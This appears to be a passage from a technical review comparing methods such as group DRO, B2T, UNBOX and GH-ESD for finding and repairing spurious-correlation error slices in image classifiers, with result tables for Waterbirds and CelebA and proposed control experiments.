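Group DRO has little effect if the network can fit every training image, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. With standard settings, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 76.9 per cent for group DRO and 60.0 per cent for ordinary training, and on CelebA it was 41.1 per cent for both. Stopping early or using a much stronger weight penalty prevents this perfect fit. With the strong penalty, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 84.6 per cent for group DRO and 21.3 per cent for ordinary training.

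Sagawa and colleagues also add C/√n_g to each group's loss, where n_g is the number of training images in the group, because a network overfits small groups more. With C = 2, the best value they found on validation images, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6 to 90.5 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 96.6 to 93.7 per cent.

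A simpler alternative is to sample each group equally often during ordinary training. In a wider search over settings, this reached 88.0 per cent accuracy on the worst Waterbirds group, compared with 91.4 per cent for group DRO.

The practitioner still needs some reliable group labels to choose these settings and measure the result. Kim and colleagues chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, but they don't say whether the groups came from the keywords or the true labels. If they used the true labels, they had information that a practitioner usually lacks. Labelling a few hundred validation images by hand would provide some of it.

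### Waterbirds before and after

The table gives the published accuracies on Waterbirds. Carnemolla and colleagues reported the UNBOX result in March 2026.

| Groups used in training | Worst group | Average | Network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 62.6% | 97.3% | Not stated | Kim and colleagues, copied from an earlier paper |
| GEORGE's clusters | 76.2% | 95.7% | Not stated | Kim and colleagues, copied from the same paper |
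| Groups from UNBOX's words | 88.6% | 91.0% | Not stated | Carnemolla and colleagues |
| Groups from B2T's keywords | 90.7% | 92.1% | ResNet-50 | Kim and colleagues |
| True groups | 89.9% | 91.5% | Not stated | Kim and colleagues, copied from the same paper |
| None (ordinary training) | 63.7% | 97.0% | ResNet-50 | Sagawa and colleagues |
| True groups | 91.4% | 93.5% | ResNet-50 | Sagawa and colleagues |

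The last two rows are the most directly comparable, because one team trained the same network both ways and searched over similar settings. The B2T and UNBOX results are also fairly comparable, since both use the same retraining procedure, though perhaps not the same network.

The comparison with GEORGE is less direct. Kim and colleagues took GEORGE's figure from the paper on Correct-N-Contrast, another method for improving worst-group accuracy, so differences in tuning may account for part of the 14.5-point gap between GEORGE and B2T. Carnemolla and colleagues report the same numbers as Kim and colleagues for ordinary training, GEORGE, B2T and the true groups, so their table isn't independent confirmation.

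Small differences in this table mean little. For the 91.4 per cent, Sagawa and colleagues give a standard deviation of 1.1 points from the limited number of test images, or an uncertainty of about 2 points either way. B2T's 90.7 is higher than the 89.9 for the true groups, but a difference this small doesn't show that its keywords work better. Chance or tuning is enough to explain it. Kim and colleagues suggest that errors in the true labels could explain it, which is less convincing for Waterbirds than for CelebA because the makers of Waterbirds chose the backgrounds themselves.

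All the methods that raise worst-group accuracy also lower average accuracy, by about 5 points for B2T. Whether this is worth it depends on how common the exceptions are where the model will be used and how serious errors on them would be.

### One slice of teddy bears

Retraining can also help show whether two slices are separate faults. If they are, repairing one should leave the other unchanged. Chen and colleagues tried this on their bear classifier, a ResNet-18. They picked the slice of white, sitting teddy bears, collected 20 matching images from data they had set aside, and trained the classifier on these for 20 more passes.

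| Validation images | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Slices that share one of the tags | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Slices that share neither tag | 82.9% | 79.1% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that error slices are not necessarily distinct bugs, because the overlapping slices improved too. This is plausible, since a classifier that confuses white teddy bears with polar bears would probably do so whether the toy is sitting or lying down. But the gain on those slices is small and has other possible explanations.

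Some images may count twice. A white, sitting teddy bear can also belong to a slice such as "white and large". The smallest slice that fits both accuracies and the method's minimum of 10 images has 16 images, of which the classifier got 8 right before retraining and 14 after. If the overlapping slices contained about 270 images, including those 16, the six corrected answers alone would raise accuracy on the overlapping slices by 2.2 points.

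The classifier may also have learned to predict "teddy bear" more often, since all 20 new images had that label. It would then do better on slices of teddy bears and worse on slices of other bears. Chen and colleagues give a similar explanation for the 3.8-point drop on the separate slices, which they attribute to overfitting on the new images. They don't report repeating the experiment with 20 random teddy bear images, which would show how much of each change came from the choice of slice.

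The experiment is a good reason to measure all the other error slices again after repairing one, including those that seem unrelated. Mixing the new images with the original training data would probably reduce the damage to other slices.

### Retraining as evidence for a slice

An improvement after retraining shows that the inferred groups were useful for training, but not that the words used to describe them are correct. Researchers often still treat it as evidence that they found the right attribute, as Carnemolla and colleagues do with UNBOX's words.

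Some methods improve worst-group accuracy without describing the spurious attribute. Just Train Twice trains one network, then trains a second with extra weight on the images that the first got wrong. It reached 83.8 per cent on the worst Waterbirds group in the table that Kim and colleagues copied. Correct-N-Contrast, which also uses a first network's predictions, reached 88.5 per cent, almost the same as UNBOX, which does name the background. Worst-group accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a method has identified the spurious attribute.

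The groups used for retraining don't have to be accurate. GEORGE's clusters helped even though the cluster containing most of the waterbirds on land could consist mainly of other waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues also report that group DRO can keep worst-group accuracy high when the groups are imperfect.

*GH-ESD* compares three methods more directly by applying the same repair procedure to the slices from each. The procedure scores each image by its similarity to the found slices, then retrains the last part of the classifier on high-scoring and low-scoring images.

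| Slices from | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, worst group | Precision@10 on CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 89.8% | 82.7% | 0.90 |
| FACTS | 88.9% | 60.0% | 0.90 |
| GH-ESD | 90.4% | 88.2% | 1.00 |

On Waterbirds, the three results differ by less than their uncertainty over ten runs. On CelebA, Domino and FACTS have the same Precision@10 but differ by 22.7 points after retraining, possibly because Precision@10 covers only the ten top-ranked images in a slice, while retraining uses many more. Whatever the reason, good retraining results are a poor substitute for checking the slice itself.

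### Shuffled groups and wrong keywords

A practitioner can test how much the discovered groups contribute by repeating the retraining with the group labels shuffled randomly among images of the same class. The group sizes, the network and the search over settings stay the same. Another comparison replaces the discovered keyword with a wrong one that matches about as many images in each class.

An invented example shows why both are useful. Suppose a method describes the exceptions among waterbirds as "on a branch", when the real problem is the land background. Branches appear with 34 of the 56 waterbirds on land and 21 of the 1,057 on water. If training gives each of four groups equal weight, waterbirds on land get these shares of the total:

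| Groups | Share of the training weight |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 1.2% |
| True groups, shuffled within each class | 2.5% |
| Groups based on "branch" | 16% |
| True groups | 25% |

Shuffling the groups still doubles the weight on waterbirds on land, because equal group weights also balance the two classes. Any gain with shuffled groups comes from this balancing, the stronger penalty or the tuning, so it is not evidence for or against the description. The keyword "branch" increases the weight about fourteenfold and would probably raise worst-group accuracy a lot, even though it names the wrong attribute.

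If retraining with the discovered groups clearly works better than retraining with shuffled ones, the grouping contains useful information about the failure. If it also works better than retraining with groups based on a rival keyword like "branch", that is some evidence for the particular description. But a description could do better just because CLIP recognises it more reliably, and neither comparison tests whether the original model relied on the attribute.

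In a related experiment on CelebA, Kim and colleagues added the meaningless keyword "face" to the correct keyword "man", and worst-group accuracy fell only slightly, from 90.4 to 90.0 per cent. This suggests that adding a useless keyword does little harm. The experiment doesn't show the accuracy with "face" alone, which is the comparison needed here.

The B2T paper compared keywords with positive and negative B2T scores without retraining, by adding them to the phrases that CLIP uses to classify birds. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 50.3 per cent with the basic phrases, 61.7 per cent with positive-scoring keywords added, and 45.4 per cent with negative-scoring ones. The choice of keywords clearly affects accuracy when they are part of CLIP's input, but it affects retraining only through the groups the keywords produce.

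In an object detection experiment, *GH-ESD* partly controls for the effect of extra training on bicycles. Fine-tuning a detector on all the training images with bicycles raised its average precision for bicycles from 27.2 to 28.6. Giving extra weight to images that matched "bicycle partially occluded by a person" raised it to 33.6. More training on bicycles therefore explains little of the gain. A fuller control would shuffle the same weights among the bicycle images to test whether the choice of images mattered.
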